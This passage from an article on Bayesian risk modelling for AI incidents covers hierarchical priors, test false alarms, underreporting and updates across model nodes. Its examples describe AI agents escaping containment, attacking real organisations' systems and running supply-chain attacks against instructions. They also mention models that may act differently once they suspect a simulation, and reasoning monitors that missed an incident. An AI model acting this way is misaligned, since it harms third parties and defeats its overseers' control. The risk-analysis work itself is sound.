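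Hierarchical models handle the differences between AI models better than one pooled rate does. They assume that each AI model has its own rate and that these rates come from a common distribution, which the analyst estimates from the data on all the AI models. If the common distribution were Beta(0.5, 9.5), with a mean of 5%, the estimate for Mythos 5 would be 17.9%, slightly below its raw rate of 21%. A model with nine runs and no unsanctioned actions would get 2.6% instead of zero, because nine runs are too few to outweigh the data from the other models. An untested model would get 5%, with a one in twenty chance that its true rate is above 19%.

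Seven models are too few to show much about how widely such rates vary, so the common distribution also needs a prior. The method also assumes that nobody could have guessed beforehand which models would behave worse. If models from the same developer tend to behave alike, the analyst can add a level for developers, but then has even fewer cases at each level.

Some incidents should not share a distribution. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, a mistake connected Anthropic's and Meta's tests to the internet, and AISI provided access on purpose. Only the OpenAI case is evidence that agents can escape containment. The others are evidence about a later node, which covers what an agent does once it has access.

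### Tests that miss things and raise false alarms

A safety test can miss a dangerous system or flag a harmless one. Suppose experts think a new system has a 10% chance of being willing to attack outsiders. A test catches 80% of such systems and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the test flags the system, the probability rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045) = 64%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.855) = 2.3%. If the test caught only 40% of dangerous systems, the probability after no flag would be 6.6%.

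Passing several tests is less reassuring if the tests make the same errors. Passing three independent tests of the first kind would lower the probability from 10% to 0.1%. If all three miss the same systems and flag the same harmless ones, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability stays at the 2.3% reached after one test.

Anthropic's experience suggests that shared blind spots are a practical problem. In September 2026, it published an assessment of four other incidents, in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. None of its earlier tests had included both mixed signs about whether the environment was real and a task with no permitted solution. Anthropic also found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because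 the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

The same error rates matter when a modeller counts flagged runs. The true share is:

(flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a monitor flags 8% of runs, catches 80% of real cases and has a false alarm rate of 5%, the true share of real cases is (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 4%. If the false alarm rate is actually 7%, the true share is only 1.4%. For rare behaviour, the modeller therefore needs a good estimate of the false alarm rate, and people have to read the flagged transcripts.

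### Incidents that nobody reports

Incident databases miss cases too. Anthropic contacted the three organisations affected by the first incidents it disclosed, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained the fourth incident. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. AISI has also reviewed about 40,000 old transcripts, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports.

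If a database records a share d of all events and lists k of them in t years, a Gamma(a, b) prior becomes a Gamma(a + k, b + d × t) posterior. Suppose the prior for successful attacks on the region's hospitals is Gamma(2, 1), which has a mean of two a year, and the database lists three attacks over three years.

| Share of attacks reported | Posterior | Attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | Gamma(5, 4) | 1.25 |
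| Half | Gamma(5, 2.5) | 2.0 |
| 30% | Gamma(5, 1.9) | 2.6 |

The same three reports can lower the estimate, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on what share of attacks is reported. The reporting share should therefore be a separate node in the model, and experts should give a range for it. The share can also change over time. For example, a law requiring hospitals to report every attack could double the number of reports even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

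The modeller also has to decide what counts as one event. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, because four runs of the same exercise attacked the same target in one of them. Seven is the right count for estimating the share of runs that go wrong, with some allowance for the similarity of those four, but it would overstate the number of organisations harmed. News stories about an incident don't add to either count.

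### Systems that change

An update can be out of date by the time the modeller finishes it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a later test of OpenAI models in which a language model simulated the whole environment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on out-of-scope software, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. AISI says the main limitation is that the models may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

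Anthropic's newer models, by contrast, behaved better than an earlier one in a simulated version of a hacking exercise. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to take a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. A modeller therefore can't assume that newer systems always behave better or always behave worse.

One remedy is to give old evidence less weight by multiplying both parameters of the old distribution by a fraction before adding results for a new model. Multiplying by a tenth turns Beta(11, 161) into Beta(1.1, 16.1), which has the same mean of 6.4% but a much wider spread. If the new model then takes unsanctioned action in 20 of 100 runs, the estimate becomes 18%. With the old evidence at full weight, it would be 11.4%.

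### Evidence the experts had already used

The data used in a Bayesian update must not have already shaped the prior. Suppose the hospital expert had already read about the six encryptions in ten attacks and raised her own estimate to Beta(10, 17). A modeller who then updates on the same ten attacks counts them twice and gets Beta(16, 21). The mean rises from 0.37 to 0.43, expected harm rises from $11.1 million to $13.0 million a year, and the range narrows as if hospitals had recorded 20 attacks instead of ten.

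Murray and colleagues give their experts incident reports before the first estimate, so a modeller who later updates on those reports would count the same evidence twice. She should record the date of each elicitation and the documents the experts saw, then update only on later observations. Some double counting may still occur, because well-connected experts may have heard about a test months before its publication. A new benchmark score doesn't cause double counting, because it leaves the experts' curve unchanged.

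### Data that contradict the prior

Before combining a prior with data, the modeller should check how surprising the data are under that prior. A Beta(1, 49) prior gives about a 3% chance of ten or more events in 122 runs. For Mythos 5 alone, it gives about a 1 in 1,500 chance of nine or more events in 43 runs. Updating the prior on the Mythos 5 data still produces an estimate of 10.8%, which lies between the prior mean of 2% and the observed rate of 21% but is poorly supported by both the prior and the data.

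When test results conflict with the experts' estimates, the experts may have been wrong, or they may have been thinking of ordinary office tasks when the test involved hacking. The modeller should first check that the estimates and the test cover the same kind of task, because no formula can correct a mismatch.

If the question and the test do match, she can use a prior that allows for the experts being wrong. Suppose she had given the experts' distribution, Beta(1, 49), a weight of 90% and reserved 10% for a much looser distribution with a higher mean, Beta(1, 4). The nine events in 43 runs are over 100 times as likely under the second distribution, so its weight rises from 10% to 93%, and the combined estimate is 20%. If the data had been close to what the experts expected, their distribution would have kept most of its weight. She has to reserve the 10% before seeing the data, because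 otherwise she is replacing the prior with one chosen to fit.

### One harm and several nodes

Analysts often observe only the final harm, so they have to use a single event to update the estimate at every node that led to it. Suppose experts expect one attempt a year to shut down ten hospitals, a 10% chance that an attempt gets into a shared supplier's network, and a 10% chance that it then spreads to ten hospitals. The model's estimated rate of successful attacks is 1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01 a year. Each of the three numbers is uncertain, with a low and a high value that are equally likely.

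| Node | Low | High | Mean before | Mean after one shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Attempt gets into the network | 2% | 18% | 10% | 16% |
| It spreads to ten hospitals | 2% | 18% | 10% | 16% |

A shutdown in the first year is nine times as likely under a node's high value as under its low one. Observing one therefore raises the probability of each node's high value from 50% to about 90%, and the annual rate from 0.01 to 0.044. A modeller who revised only the number of attempts would get 0.016.

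Repeated harms also make the estimates for different nodes depend on each other. In the hospital model, suppose the second step's probability is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, and the third's 0.1 or 0.3. Three successful attacks in a year raise the probability of the higher value from 50% to 68% for both steps. If network logs then show that the second step's probability is 0.2, the third step's is 91% likely to be 0.3, but if they show 0.6, it is 57% likely to be 0.3. If separate panels estimated the two steps, they have to revise their estimates together.

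Failed attacks also help update the estimates for individual nodes. In the AISI case, the agent's attempt to plant malicious code passed several steps and failed when the maintainer refused it. That should raise the probability that an agent tries such an attack and slightly lower the probability that a maintainer accepts the code. With a Beta(1, 4) prior, for example, the probability of acceptance would fall from 20% to 17%. A modeller who recorded only that no harm occurred would lower both probabilities.
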